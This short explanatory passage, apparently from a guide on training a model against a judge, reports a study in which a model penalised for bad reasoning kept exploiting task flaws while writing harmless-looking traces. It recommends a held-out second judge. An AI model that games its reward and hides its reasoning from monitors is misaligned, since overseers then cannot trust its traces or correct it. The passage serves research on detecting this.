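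Training the writer against a judge also risks teaching it to hide bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model for bad reasoning in its traces. The model kept exploiting flaws in its tasks but wrote traces that looked harmless. A developer who trains on a judge's verdicts should therefore keep a second judge out of training, to check whether the arguments have become sounder or only harder to fault.
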